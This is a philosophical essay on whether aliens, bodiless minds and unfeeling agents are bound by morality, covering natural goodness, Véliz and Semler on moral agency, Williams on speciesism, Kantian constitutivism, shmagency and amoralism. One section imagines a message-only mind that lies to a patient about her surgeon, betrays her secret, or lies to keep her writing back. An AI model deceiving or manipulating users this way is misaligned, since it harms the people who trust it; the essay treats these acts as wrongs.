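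Losing a body would not make a will holy. A bodiless mind would not get hungry, but it could still be vain, or jealous of another mind that had proved a theorem first. If it wanted to steal the proof, "ought" would apply to it as much as to the first treasurer.

### What wolves need

Philippa Foot, Rosalind Hursthouse and Michael Thompson connect morality with need in a different way, through the kind of living thing a person is. A rose with soft thorns is defective, even if a gardener prefers it that way, because roses use their thorns to keep animals from eating them. These philosophers think a cruel or dishonest person is defective as a human being in much the same sense. Their view is often called "natural goodness".

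Thompson studied statements such as "wolves hunt in packs", which describe a life form, the way a particular kind of creature lives. Such a statement can be true even if most individuals don't fit it, as with "acorns grow into oaks", since most acorns rot. Foot based judgements about defects on statements of this kind. She argued that a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, because wolves live by hunting together. By the same reasoning, a man who breaks his promises whenever it suits him is defective, because humans live by relying on each other's word.

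Applying the theory requires knowing what living well is for a given kind of creature. Steven Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, notes that Foot is rather vague about this, except to say that for humans it is more than surviving and reproducing. Hursthouse is more specific. She judges the more sophisticated animals by four ends: their own survival, the continuation of the species, their characteristic pleasures and freedom from pain, and, if they are social, the good functioning of the group.

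Even with this list, the lazy wolf isn't obviously defective, since a pack may do fine with one idler. According to Moral Apologetics, in *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2*, the philosopher John Hare doubts that the question has a definite answer, because a trait's usefulness depends on circumstances. Chrisoula Andreou, whom Hendley cites, argues that the reasonable default is to regard a "mixed moral type" of person as naturally sound. In the bargaining simulations, too, greedy and modest players sometimes settled into a stable mixture.

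If the theory of natural goodness is right, a rational creature of another kind has its own standards. One of Darwin's bees would be defective if she spared her brothers. A Martian whose species lived without promises would not be defective for breaking one he had made to a human. Humans could still defend themselves against him without thinking him wicked. In "What Is It to Wrong Someone?" (2004), Thompson himself puzzled over what two people must share before one can wrong the other. He considered a common practice, a common life form and reason itself. If they must share a life form, humans and Martians could harm each other but not wrong each other.

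A bodiless mind may not have a life form. If only one has ever existed, there is no way of living that is typical of its kind. Engineers may have built it for some purpose, but if it failed to serve that purpose it would be a faulty product, like a blunt chisel, and nobody thinks a blunt chisel has done wrong. So we couldn't use the theory to condemn such a mind or to call it good.

### The wolf that asks why

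John McDowell raised a different problem in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995). He imagined a wolf that acquires reason and can now ask why it should hunt with the others, as it always has. Even if it agrees that wolves need to hunt together, it can still wonder whether to idle through the hunt and take its share of the meat afterwards.

The wolf has made no logical mistake. Humans have thirty-two teeth, but a man who knows this and knows that he is human can't conclude that he has thirty-two. In the same way, the wolf can't infer what it needs from what wolves need. McDowell also thinks that reason brings a new kind of freedom. Once the wolf can consider other ways of acting, the habits of its species become one more fact it has to weigh.

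McDowell does not defend free-riding. He thinks people come to see moral reasons through their upbringing, which gives them a "second nature", and that a person brought up well can recognise that an act is cruel without first checking what the human species needs.

Foot later replied that the wolf's question rests on an unjustified assumption. A person who asks why he should keep his promise seems to assume that he could first settle what it is rational to do and then judge morality by that standard. Foot thought that giving weight to promises is part of reasoning well for a human being, so he has no such independent standard. Thompson's account of how people know their own life form supports her view. On his account, humans know part of what a human life is by living one, rather than by observation, as a zoologist learns about wolves.

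Hendley thinks that McDowell needs some of this theory himself. If a moral upbringing had no further basis, it might be like learning a game that people could play by other rules or not play at all. Seeing how the virtues help humans to live well can reassure a decent person that she hasn't just learned a game. But this helps only someone who already cares about morality. The idle wolf wants to know why it should pull its weight, not whether doing so is a mere convention.

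McDowell's point also makes it harder for an unusual mind to excuse itself. If the wolf can't settle what to do by noting what wolves need, a thoughtful bee can't justify killing her brothers by noting that bees do it. And a mind without a species can't conclude that it may lie just because no species of its own depends on honesty.

### Must a moral agent feel anything?

Many sentimentalists think a mind without emotions could know every fact about a cruel act and still not judge it wrong. On this view, and on Hume's, a mind without a body might still make moral judgements if it could pity someone.

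Carissa Véliz defends a modern version of the view in *Moral zombies* (2021). In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. It could give to charity, and it could insult, betray and threaten people, but it would never feel remorse and would never have felt pain. Véliz thinks it could have a moral impact on the world, as a hurricane can, but could not be a moral agent or be responsible for what it did.

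Véliz argues that a moral agent has to act for moral reasons, and that a reason has to matter to the one who acts on it. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and it stops. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason if it doesn't know what pain is. It may have "values" in the sense of a list of items, each with a number for its importance, but she thinks that nothing can really value anything unless it feels. A little experience is enough, because someone who knows what pain is like can sympathise with a woman in labour without ever having given birth.

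Véliz had in mind the algorithms that select job applicants or estimate the risk that someone will commit a crime, and part of her case was that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. Chatbots now decline requests on moral grounds and change their answers when users argue with them, so her case now depends more on whether morality requires feeling.

She also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the companies that make them will escape blame. The danger is real, but blaming one agent doesn't require excusing another. The guilt of soldiers who carry out a massacre doesn't reduce the guilt of the general who ordered it.

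Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies by going through what a moral agent has to be able to do.

- It has to act, which requires beliefs and desires. But believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of longing.
- It has to have moral concepts, or concepts like pain that moral reasoning uses. When people think about somebody else's pain, they already use the concept from the outside.
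- It has to respond to moral reasons. If it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason, it has done so.
- It has to understand why acts are wrong. Semler takes this to include being able to explain the reasons in its own words and apply them to similar cases.

Véliz asks for only some experience of pain, a requirement that is harder to dismiss. Semler replies that people can't understand depression just by extrapolating from ordinary sadness, and that they can see it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. But Semler admits that everyone in these examples has felt something, and that the argument is partly speculative because no existing being understands morality without any experience.

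A colour-blind driver who can't see that a traffic light is red can still know that the top lamp means stop, so the police can fairly fine him for ignoring it. Perhaps a zombie could likewise learn from other people what hurts them and be answerable for doing it anyway. Véliz could object that the driver understands why he has to stop because he knows what it is like to be hurt in a crash. The example makes it plausible that an unfeeling mind could follow moral rules reliably, but not that it would understand what they are for.

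If Semler is right, there could be moral agents who are not moral patients, which Haksar thought impossible in any full sense. For example, a zombie could wrong us even though we could not hurt it.

### Which side are you on?

Véliz and Semler both look for conditions that an agent of any species would have to meet. Bernard Williams distrusted attempts to judge human life from entirely outside it. In *The Human Prejudice*, he defended favouring human beings just because they are human. His main opponent was Peter Singer, who calls this "speciesism" and, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, compares it in important respects with the biases behind racism and sexism.

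When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking how self-aware the victims are. Williams thought that "they're human" is a reason by itself, and that it doesn't imply that humans matter to the universe. The universe has no point of view, but humans matter to humans. He thought this differed from racism because racists who had to justify themselves usually made further, false claims about their victims' intelligence or character, while people who rescue human beings don't feel any need for a further claim.

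Singer and other utilitarians sometimes appeal to an ideal observer, who is aware of all the suffering in the world and cares equally about every creature that suffers. Williams thought that being this observer, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on that concern would annihilate the planet to end the suffering. In his view, people can and should extend their sympathy to other animals, but doing so is itself a human, or humane, thing to do. He wrote that people's inability to care equally about all suffering is "a condition of our existence and our sanity."

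At the end of the essay, Williams imagines intelligent aliens arriving on Earth. If they want to kill everybody, the case is easy, and humans defend themselves. But they might instead be benevolent and reasonable, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they intend to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. The resisters' slogan would be something like "Defend humanity." Williams thinks everyone would understand it, because it appeals to a loyalty people already rely on whenever they give human beings special consideration.

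The collaborators might appeal to principles that any rational being could share. Williams accepts that such principles may exist, but thinks they might not tell two very different species how to live together. In a note, he points out that even Kant, who meant the moral law for all rational agents, wrote that we must always treat *humanity* as an end. (Kantians usually reply that Kant meant the capacity to set oneself goals, which an alien could have.) If shared principles do settle the matter, he thinks, the aliens might use them to conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Collaborators who hesitated couldn't be sure that their hesitation wasn't another self-serving prejudice, and the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

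But members of any group can ask each other that question, and white people have asked it of other white people who supported equal rights. Williams also argued against the comparison with racism on the grounds that animals can't argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them, whereas a man who thinks this is the only question about women is already prejudiced. But the aliens can argue with us. Species loyalty therefore looks much more like loyalty to a race or a nation in the case Williams chose to illustrate it than it does when people choose between a child and a chicken.

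Williams compares the resisters to a people defending its culture against a more powerful one, and many readers will sympathise with them for that reason. But then the resisters are justified because somebody is trying to take over their lives, and the aliens could say the same if humans landed on their planet. *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (The Daily Princetonian, 2002) observed that the invaders in *Independence Day*, Williams's easy case, seem to live peacefully with each other while they plunder planets, much as humans have treated nature. They may be loyal to their species too. In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Christopher Grau defends Williams against Singer and against Julian Savulescu, who also objects that species membership is arbitrary.

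Williams argues more convincingly that humans must judge from a human point of view than that their judgements should favour humans. Humans have to reason with their own concepts and reactions, and this isn't a defect, since the aliens have to reason with theirs. In McNaughton's sentence with two blanks, this puts humans in the first blank and leaves the second open. A thoroughly human judge could decide that an octopus or a Martian had the better claim. It also doesn't follow that the aliens are outside morality. Williams describes them as benevolent and fair-minded, and the story would be much less troubling if they weren't.

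### A mind that can only send messages

Imagine a mind that has no body, needs nothing and can't be harmed. It can affect the world only by sending written messages. Every evening it writes to Irena, a widow waiting for an operation.

It can lie to Irena. If it believes her surgeon has lost several patients but writes that he has never lost one, intending her to believe it, it has done everything a human liar does. It can betray her by promising to keep quiet about her debts and then telling her son. It can also comfort her at three in the morning, when her friends are asleep. It can do all this without a voice or a hand, but it needs somebody who can be frightened, trusting or ashamed, as Irena can.

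A mind with no needs will never owe anyone for food or have to share it. It also has fewer temptations than most people, though it might still lie to keep someone writing back.

Its safety from harm matters more on some theories of morality. Irena can't punish it, and it needs nothing that she could withhold, so Hume's circumstances of justice don't hold between them. If duties are only the terms of a bargain for mutual benefit, as in Gauthier's theory, it owes her nothing. Most people would think it had wronged her by telling her son about the debts, and if they are right, morality is more than a bargain.

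A bodiless mind's lack of power limits what anyone can ask of it. It can't sit by a sick woman's bed, so it does nothing wrong by not being there. But if she writes to it that she has taken too many pills, it can send for an ambulance, and not doing so would be a serious failure. If the connection breaks and later returns, it still has to keep any secret she has told it.

If the mind has no feelings, Véliz would say it has no duties, even though it can reach Irena. The lie about the surgeon would then be the fault of whoever built the mind or set it to work, and if nobody did, it would be nobody's fault. Semler could say that the mind itself lied to her and deserves the blame. It would then also have to comfort her honestly. It could write that the operation is common and that her son will be there when she wakes up, if both are true, but not that it has been worrying about her all day.

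## Does being an agent bring moral requirements with it?

The mind that writes to Irena has no body or needs, and perhaps no feelings, but it decides what to write to her. Some philosophers think that making decisions is enough to bring it under moral requirements. In their view, anything that acts for reasons is committed to certain standards, whatever it is made of and whatever it wants, and the basic requirements of morality follow from those standards. If they are right, Harman's story about the Martians is mistaken, because any agent must have some reason to spare us.

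### Why Kant looked beyond human nature

In the *Groundwork*, Kant argued that morality cannot be based on human nature, because a moral law must hold absolutely and human nature could have been different. Humans happen to feel pity and dread disgrace. If lying were wrong because of those feelings, it would not be wrong for a creature without them, or for a human who lost them. Kant concluded that a principle based on such feelings could guide the people who had them but could not be a law.

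Hume could accept all of this and still deny that such laws exist. So Kant also had to work out what the law would be and show that rational beings are subject to it.

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, reconstructs Kant's account of what a law for every rational being would be. Suppose God's command were the reason people had to make only promises they meant to keep. The rule would then apply only to those who had to obey God. A law for every rational being can't depend on a further law in this way, so it has to be a law because of its own form, which for Kant means that it must hold universally. The categorical imperative therefore requires agents to act only on principles they could will as laws for everyone. In Kant's example, a man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises.

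Kant found it harder to show that anyone is subject to this law. In the *Groundwork* he argued that a rational being has to think of itself as free when it decides what to do. Its will must follow some law, but a law from outside would take away its freedom, so the only law left is the categorical imperative.

Korsgaard defends the first premise with a story about a woman who knows that a device in her brain is controlling all her thoughts today. She decides to work, then realises that the device made her decide this. She rebels by deciding to go shopping, then realises that the device may have caused that too. Guessing what it will do never helps her decide. To do anything, she has to ignore it and choose as if she were free.

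Kant later gave up this proof and called our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason". In a footnote to his book on religion, he allowed that a supremely rational being might calculate how to satisfy its inclinations without ever suspecting that a moral law existed. He thought that no amount of clever reasoning would lead such a being to the law. Many people who worry about minds outside morality have this kind of being in mind.

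### Foot and the rules of etiquette

In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Philippa Foot questioned whether a rule gives everyone a reason to follow it just because it applies to everyone. Her example was the rule of etiquette that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. The rule is categorical in the sense that it still applies to a guest who thinks it silly and doesn't care what his hosts think of him. Yet hardly anyone would say that this guest has a reason to follow it, or that he is irrational if he doesn't.

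Moral rules apply even to people who don't care about them. Foot argued that this can't be what gives them their special authority, since the same is true of the rules of etiquette. She suspected that morality feels inescapable largely because of how people teach it. In her view, a man who cares nothing for justice may be a villain without being inconsistent.

Foot did not think this made morality fragile. The people of Leningrad defended their city through the siege without worrying that only their shared devotion to it held them together. Decent people could likewise think of themselves as volunteers for justice.

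Foot could say that Harman's Martians do wrong even if they have no reason to stop. She later replaced this view with a theory of natural goodness, but that theory ties an agent's reasons to its species, so it also gives the Martians no reason to spare humans. To answer her, a Kantian has to find something in agency itself that gives every agent a reason to be moral.

### Chess and its aim

Constitutivists try to derive the basic norms of action from what it is to be an agent, and they usually explain the idea with chess. Someone who pushes the pieces around with no thought of checkmate isn't playing chess at all. Anyone who does play aims at checkmate, and that aim makes some moves better than others, whether she is playing for money or to please her grandfather. If action also has a built-in aim, every agent has a standard of success that doesn't depend on what else it wants.

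Constitutivists disagree about what that aim is. David Velleman thinks agents aim to make sense to themselves. Korsgaard thinks that in acting, an agent makes itself into a single being that can be the author of what it does.

In her recent paper on Kant, Korsgaard derives two requirements from this. To act is to cause something, so an agent must take the means to its ends, or its action will have no effect. The effect must also be the agent's own doing, so the agent must follow a principle it has chosen for itself. Kant thought only the second requirement needed a special proof, because he assumed that a desire for the end explains why people must take the means. Korsgaard replies that a desire creates no requirement. A man may long to see Venice all his life without being required to buy a ticket. He has to buy one, or find another way to get there, only once he has decided to go.

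If both requirements come from the nature of action, an agent can't accept the first and demand a separate proof of the second. Kant's clever calculator would then be impossible as he described it, because it too must choose the principles it acts on. But Korsgaard adds that Kant still had to prove a connection between autonomy and morality, by showing that the principles an agent should adopt are those it would take to be laws for anyone in its circumstances.

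Constitutivists don't have to claim that every mind would accept this argument. Yudkowsky's mind with the little grey man in it might hear all of it and reject it. If the argument is sound, the requirements still apply to that mind, just as a chess player can be in check without noticing.

### From acting to valuing humanity

Korsgaard gave a fuller argument from action to morality in the 1996 book that also contains her argument about public reasons. The argument can be sketched with the example of a nurse who wants to slip away early from a night shift.

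1. The nurse can step back from her wish and ask whether to act on it, so the wish alone doesn't settle what she does.
2. She needs a reason, and to treat something as a reason she has to accept a principle that makes it one.
3. Her principles express what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. She thinks of herself as a nurse, and a nurse doesn't abandon her patients.
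4. She could give up nursing, or her religion, or her marriage. But if she had no practical identity at all, nothing would count as a reason for her, and she could not act.
5. Her need for some identity or other comes from being a creature that reflects before it acts. If she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must think it matters that such creatures live by their identities.
6. So she must value her own humanity.

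"Humanity" here means being a creature that reflects and needs reasons, so a Martian could have it. Korsgaard thought alien scientists would share our most general ideas of the right and the good, because they must already have asked themselves what they ought to believe. Their answers might differ from ours because they would face different problems.

Korsgaard points out that the first three steps leave the content of an agent's principles almost completely open. An agent may follow a law that covers only the desire of the moment, or one that covers the interests of its whole life, which makes it an egoist. Only an agent whose law covers every rational being follows the moral law. G. A. Cohen argued the same point using the example of an idealised Mafioso living by a code of strength and honour. He might die rather than betray his associates, but feel no obligation to the shopkeepers he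 threatens.

Korsgaard's argument applies to the Mafioso only if the fifth step holds, and that step is open to doubt. A retired man may need some hobby to stay sane, and may love his stamp collection, without thinking it matters whether creatures who need hobbies have them. Korsgaard could answer that the retired man would still have plenty of other reasons without his hobby, whereas a person with no practical identity would have none. That makes the cases different, but the Mafioso could still say that his code matters to him and that he has no opinion about the importance of reflective creatures in general.

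Even if the Mafioso values his own humanity, he can say that the shopkeeper's humanity is a source of reasons only for the shopkeeper. Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone won't take him any further, which is why she also argues that reasons are public by nature. In a later paper, *Valuing Our Humanity*, she writes that people take the things that are good for them to be "good absolutely", and so express a value they necessarily place on themselves. If the Mafioso thought his daughter's happiness was good absolutely, he could hardly deny that the happiness of the shopkeeper's daughter was too. But he may think only that it is good for his family, and that seems to be enough for him to act on, for example when he plans a wedding.

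The argument is weakest where it moves from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's, and this weakness matters most when the agent is an alien. An alien could accept all six steps and still treat humans as the Mafioso treats shopkeepers.

### Declining to be an agent

In *Agency, shmagency*, the philosopher David Enoch (2006) attacked an earlier step in the strategy. He argued that even if action has a built-in aim, this doesn't give anyone a reason to pursue it. The aim of chess gives a player reasons only if she has some reason to play. If a fire breaks out during a match, the players should leave, however promising the next move looks.

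He thought the same was true of agency, and imagined a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without the aim in question. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it replies that she may classify its movements however she likes, and that it is happy performing "shmactions". She would have to give it a reason to be an agent, and that reason can't come from the aim of agency, because the shmagent doesn't share that aim.

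Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replied that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it is the widest enterprise, since people who play chess, bake bread or run for office are all exercising agency. Second, a person can question agency only by exercising it. A chess player can stop playing and ask whether the game is worth her time, but someone who asks whether to go on being an agent is still weighing reasons, which is what agents do. This is true even of someone deciding whether to end her agency by suicide.

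Ferrero accepts that some things, such as stones, are indifferent to agency, but they don't raise objections to constitutivism. If a truly indifferent being happened to make the sounds of the shmagent's speech, he thinks it would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot that had memorized the speech.

The shmagent also cannot merely pretend to be an agent. Pretending is intentional, so anyone who pretended to be an agent would already be one. Chess is different, because a prisoner with a gun to his head may move the pieces without really playing.

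In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) answered that it doesn't matter whether anyone could raise the objection consistently. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that writing papers, as opposed to books, corrupts the mind. She is inconsistent, but her argument may still be sound, and others who write papers will have to deal with it. Enoch also denied that people should do something just because they can't help doing it. A man who couldn't stop playing a game of stealing food from children would not therefore have a reason to steal it.

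Ferrero's reply rules out a critic who stands outside agency, and he didn't claim that it does more. It doesn't explain why the aim of agency has authority over agents.

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) looks for that authority elsewhere, because he thinks agency is easy to escape. People escape it every time they fall asleep. Someone has to act in order to stop being an agent, but he also has to do something in his office in order to leave it, and that doesn't make the office inescapable. Silverstein thinks agency is special because only agents can have reasons for action. A sleeping man has no reason to wake up, because he can't do anything for a reason until he wakes.

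On this account, a soldier can sensibly ask whether to throw himself on a grenade. The norm of agency answers his question, and may require him to do something that will end his agency. But a shmagent that asks for a reason to become an agent can't have one. Silverstein adds that the word "shmaction" doesn't help, because saying that shmagents perform "shmactions" no more shows that they have reasons than saying that rocks perform "ractions" would show that rocks do.

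In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen (2018) argues that this focuses on the wrong question. A mind that could think but not act might follow the debate and ask, out of curiosity, whether agents have any reason to be agents. Constitutivists can reply that perhaps they don't. A tomato is red because of how its surface reflects light, and explaining this doesn't require another red thing. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why some considerations are reasons, even if there is no prior reason to be an agent.

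This does seem to answer Enoch's original demand, but it leaves constitutivists to supply the explanation. Paakkunainen sketches one in which reasons are the considerations that good deliberation takes into account, and good deliberation may simply be deliberation that meets the standards of agency. She sees that this needs support, because a jewel thief can deliberate very well as a jewel thief and still ignore good reasons to leave the jewels alone. She suggests describing the standards of agency independently, then checking whether they match our firmest judgements about what people have reason to do. A close match would be good evidence about humans, but much weaker evidence about an alien whose firmest judgements differed from ours.

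If Silverstein is right, a visitor from another planet either is an agent, and so subject to whatever norm comes with agency, or has no reasons for action at all. In the second case it would be outside morality in the same way as a cat, even if it could destroy a city. On his view, then, whether the visitor is subject to that norm depends on what a being needs to count as an agent.

### Thin agents and thick ones

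The philosopher Evan Tiffany argues that constitutivists use two notions of agency. The thin notion covers anything that can act for reasons. Anyone who argues about what to do must be an agent in this sense, but so is a swindler, and no moral requirements follow from it. The thick notion adds something, such as, in Korsgaard's version, a commitment to the categorical imperative. Moral requirements may follow from thick agency, but a being could decline to be that kind of agent and still act for reasons. Tiffany thinks constitutivists show that thin agency is inescapable and then draw conclusions that only thick agency supports.

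Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, considers this too quick. Constitutivists say that the only relevant kind of agency is thick, so a critic who assumes a thinner kind begs the question. That reply is partly fair, but they still have to show that the swindler relies on a thick principle when he plans his fraud, and the fact that he acts for reasons doesn't show it.

Leffler revives Enoch's objection with more detailed characters. His Martians, unrelated to Harman's, do things because of what they believe and desire. His Saturnians have "besires", single mental states that both represent the world and push them to respond to it. Neither species has any universal principles in its psychology, so on Korsgaard's theory neither acts. Yet both are intelligent and well informed, and they reflect, compare options and can say why they did something.

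Suppose one of these Martians is choosing between two paths. He notes that the northern one is shorter and that the southern one will hurt his feet less, gives each fact some weight, and goes south. He seems to have gone south for a reason, in the ordinary sense of the word. Leffler argues that a theory of reasons ought to cover the Martian's reasons as well as ours, and that if constitutivists can't explain his, they probably haven't explained ours either.

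Silverstein's paper suggests a reply. If some feature makes action what it is, a being without it would not be "very similar" to an agent, just as a game with no board, no pieces and different rules would not be very similar to chess. A constitutivist could also argue that Leffler has unintentionally given the Martian this feature, because the Martian needs a standard to weigh sore feet against a longer walk, and a standard must also apply to similar walks tomorrow.

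This has some merit, and Leffler allows that the categorical imperative might govern the Martians without their realising it, though he thinks showing this would take a lot of argument. But the standard the Martian needs may cover only his own feet. That would make him an egoist in Korsgaard's scheme, consistent from one day to the next and indifferent to everybody else.

### Caligula without a mistake

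In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), Sharon Street defends what she calls Humean constructivism. She agrees with constitutivists that reasons exist only from the point of view of creatures that value things, and that valuing has standards of its own. For example, a woman who says her health matters more to her than anything, and knowingly does nothing to protect it, doesn't value it as she claims. But Street thinks these standards don't require an agent to value anything in particular. An agent has reason to do whatever follows from the values it already has, once it has corrected its factual and logical mistakes. Nothing in the nature of valuing therefore guarantees that agents who start from different values will end with the same reasons.

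The hardest case for Street is the ideally coherent Caligula, a character Allan Gibbard had used against Korsgaard. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has his facts right, chooses effective means, and has no conflicts among his values. In a 2009 paper on such characters, Street accepts that he would have most reason to torture people. She thinks this seems absurd mainly because we picture an ordinary man with one monstrous desire added. A real emperor has friends, fears and vanities that his cruelty would constantly conflict with. Someone who had no value that conflicted with torture would be much stranger, more like an alien than a human being.

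On her view, Caligula's neighbours still have excellent reasons to lock him up. They can also call him vicious, as Foot would have done, but they can't correctly say that he has reasoned badly.

A Kantian would say that Caligula contradicts himself. Caligula reflects on his love of torture, endorses it, and treats his endorsement as enough to make it a reason. His victim endorses being left alone. The Kantian asks why a reflective being's endorsement would give reasons in one case but not the other. Caligula will answer that the first endorsement is his. The Kantian has to prove that this answer is contradictory, and can't just point out that it is unfair, because Caligula already knows that.

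Michael Smith, another constitutivist, thinks that a perfectly functioning agent would have certain desires that hold its psychology together, and that these would dispose it to help others, sometimes even by giving up its life. On his view, an agent's reasons depend on what its perfected counterpart would want, so Caligula has reasons to be kind that he doesn't recognise. Leffler asks why anyone should take advice from a perfect counterpart when a slightly imperfect one might do, just as a knife needn't be perfectly sharp to cut bread. A Humean would also question whether Caligula is imperfect, since he is coherent by hypothesis. Smith has to show that this coherence is incomplete without assuming that cruelty is a defect.

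Street seems to have the easier task when the agent is wholly alien, since a single coherent and indifferent example would prove her point. But a description can sound coherent and hide a contradiction. Anyone can describe a mathematician who has found the largest prime number, and it takes a proof to show that no such number exists. Kantians in effect claim that Caligula is like this mathematician. They have a good case that an alien agent must take the means to its ends and keep to its own principles. They have not produced a comparable proof that it must care about anyone else, and until they do, it is reasonable to think that Caligula is possible.

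A moral realist can accept that Caligula is possible. Enoch is a realist, and he never meant the shmagency objection to excuse anyone from morality. On his kind of view, Caligula's values may fit together perfectly and still be wrong, just as a conspiracy theorist's beliefs may all support each other and still be false. Realists of this kind can say that suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it, whatever they value, and that Caligula has missed this fact. He would then have escaped morality only in the sense that it doesn't move him.

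Realists have to explain how anyone could know such a fact. Street argued in 2006 that natural selection shaped human values without regard to independent moral truths, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the two matched. A species of Caligulas would make the problem worse. They could say that humans object to torture only because human ancestors needed each other's help, and humans could give an equally unflattering account of how the Caligulas came to enjoy it. A realist who thinks humans are right has to say what evidence humans have that the Caligulas lack.

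## Can a mind understand morality and not care about it?

A realist may think that Caligula has missed a fact about suffering. Suppose someone points it out to him, and he now accepts that torture is wrong but keeps torturing people without any reluctance. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, someone who makes moral judgments but is not moved by them at all. The swindler who agrees that it is wrong to rob pensioners would be another, if amoralists are possible.

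Motivational internalists think a mind cannot understand morality and not care about it, because they hold that every sincere moral judgment comes with some motivation. Bromwich (2013) points out that they can hold this whether they take the judgment to be a belief or something more like a desire. The motivation can be weak, so a woman who thinks she ought to visit her uncle but stays at home is not a counterexample if she felt some pull to go. Most internalists also make exceptions for depression and weakness of will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006). Externalists reply that judgment and motivation usually go together only because of what people are like.

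If the internalists are right, a mind that doesn't care about morality makes no real moral judgments, however fluently it talks about right and wrong.

### Invisible quotation marks

The internalist has to explain what the swindler means when he says that robbing pensioners is wrong. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who thought that moral judgments work like instructions, proposed in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people sometimes use moral words in inverted commas. On this view, the swindler means only that his act is what other people call "wrong". In the same way, an atheist waiter can warn a customer that a dish is forbidden without believing that anyone has forbidden it.

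David Brink objected in "Externalist Moral Realism" (1986) that this explanation doesn't take the amoralist seriously enough. Some people do use moral words in Hare's way, but we can also imagine someone who thinks that an act really is wrong and asks why he should care. He seems to be asking an intelligible question about morality itself, not about what other people call wrong.

A swindler who disagrees with his neighbours is harder for Hare to explain. Suppose they all think eating meat is fine, and he has read the arguments and concluded that it is wrong, but he still eats a steak every evening and enjoys it. His "wrong" can't mean "what people here call wrong", because nobody here calls eating meat wrong. Hare could say that the swindler is reporting what his neighbours' principles imply. But the swindler may think those principles are mistaken too, and then it is hard to see whose view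 he could be reporting.

Internalists can question whether we are really imagining what Brink says we are. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), compares the amoralist to a person blind from birth who has a reliable method of applying colour words correctly. Philosophers still disagree about whether she has the concept of red, so the amoralist's correct use of "wrong" can't settle whether he has the concept of wrongness.

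This debate seems to me a draw. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (1999) offered a sensible way to approach it. In her example, Patrick could help a politically persecuted stranger at no apparent risk. A friend tells him that he is morally obliged to, and he agrees but says he can't be bothered. He might be lying to end the conversation, or confused about what he has agreed to, or he might mean it and not care. Svavarsdóttir thinks we should choose between these explanations by finding out more about Patrick, whereas an internalist rules out the last one in advance.

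### Is it a fetish to want to do right?

Smith's main argument against externalism is about good people, not amoralists. In his example, a voter has always supported the libertarians for moral reasons. A friend persuades her that justice favours the social democrats, and by election day she wants to vote for them. Motivation follows judgment in this way quite reliably in good and strong-willed people, and Smith thinks externalists can't properly explain why.

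The internalist can simply say that the new motive came with the new judgment. The externalist needs a separate desire to connect them. It can't be a desire for a libertarian victory, because that would have kept motivating her to support the libertarians. Smith argues that only a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, could keep her motives in line with her judgments as they change. But then she wants justice, or her children's welfare, only because these are right. Smith thinks good people care about such things directly, and that caring directly only about rightness is "a fetish or moral vice".

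David Copp replied that a person can want to do what is right and also care directly about her children. Or she might be disposed to start wanting whatever she comes to believe is right, without a general desire to do what is right. Svavarsdóttir defends something closer to the picture Smith rejects. In her view, the desire to be moral can produce a concern that later motivates a person without it. A man might start visiting a housebound neighbour because he thinks he should, and later go because he wants to know how she is.

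I find these replies convincing. The desire to do right is also sometimes the best thing about a person. A judge who dislikes a defendant and has no direct concern for him can still give him a fair hearing because it is her duty, and it would be strange to call that motive a fetish.

Smith's own internalism is milder than his argument against externalists might suggest. He holds that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. On this view Patrick may be possible after all, but his reasoning is faulty. Street and the Kantians disagreed, in the case of Caligula, about whether indifference to morality is a fault in reasoning, so their dispute bears on whether a mind like Patrick's is irrational.

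### The gangster who loves his mother

In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams asked what an amoralist's life would be like. An amoralist has to do without some familiar thoughts. If he resents being cheated, for instance, and believes the cheat had no right to do it, he is using the kind of idea he claims to reject.

Williams then asked whether the man cares about anybody. He pictured a figure from a gangster film, ruthless and rather glamorous, who cares about his mother or his child. This man is still an amoralist, because general considerations don't move him and he helps people only when he feels like it. But when his mother is ill, he helps her because *she needs it*. Williams thought that anyone who can act on that thought already has the beginnings of a moral outlook. To bring him further into morality, we would have to get him to imagine more people's needs and respond to them, which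 would extend his sympathies rather than give him a new kind of reason.

Nothing forces the gangster to extend his concern to more people. His reason for helping his mother may be that she is his mother, and Nagel's critics showed how hard it is to argue anyone out of that kind of reason. Williams didn't claim otherwise. He wanted to show that the gangster is closer to being moral than people assume when they picture a completely selfish man who must be argued into being good.

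The traders on the beach are further from morality than the gangster, although they behave much better. They keep every agreement but never act because the other needs something. If one of them began leaving an extra sack in a bad winter, expecting nothing in return, Williams would see the same beginning of morality that he found in the gangster.

Williams thought it would be idiotic to try to argue a man who cares for nobody into morality. He had psychopaths in mind, and psychologists have since tried to find out what psychopaths understand about morality.

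### What psychopaths know

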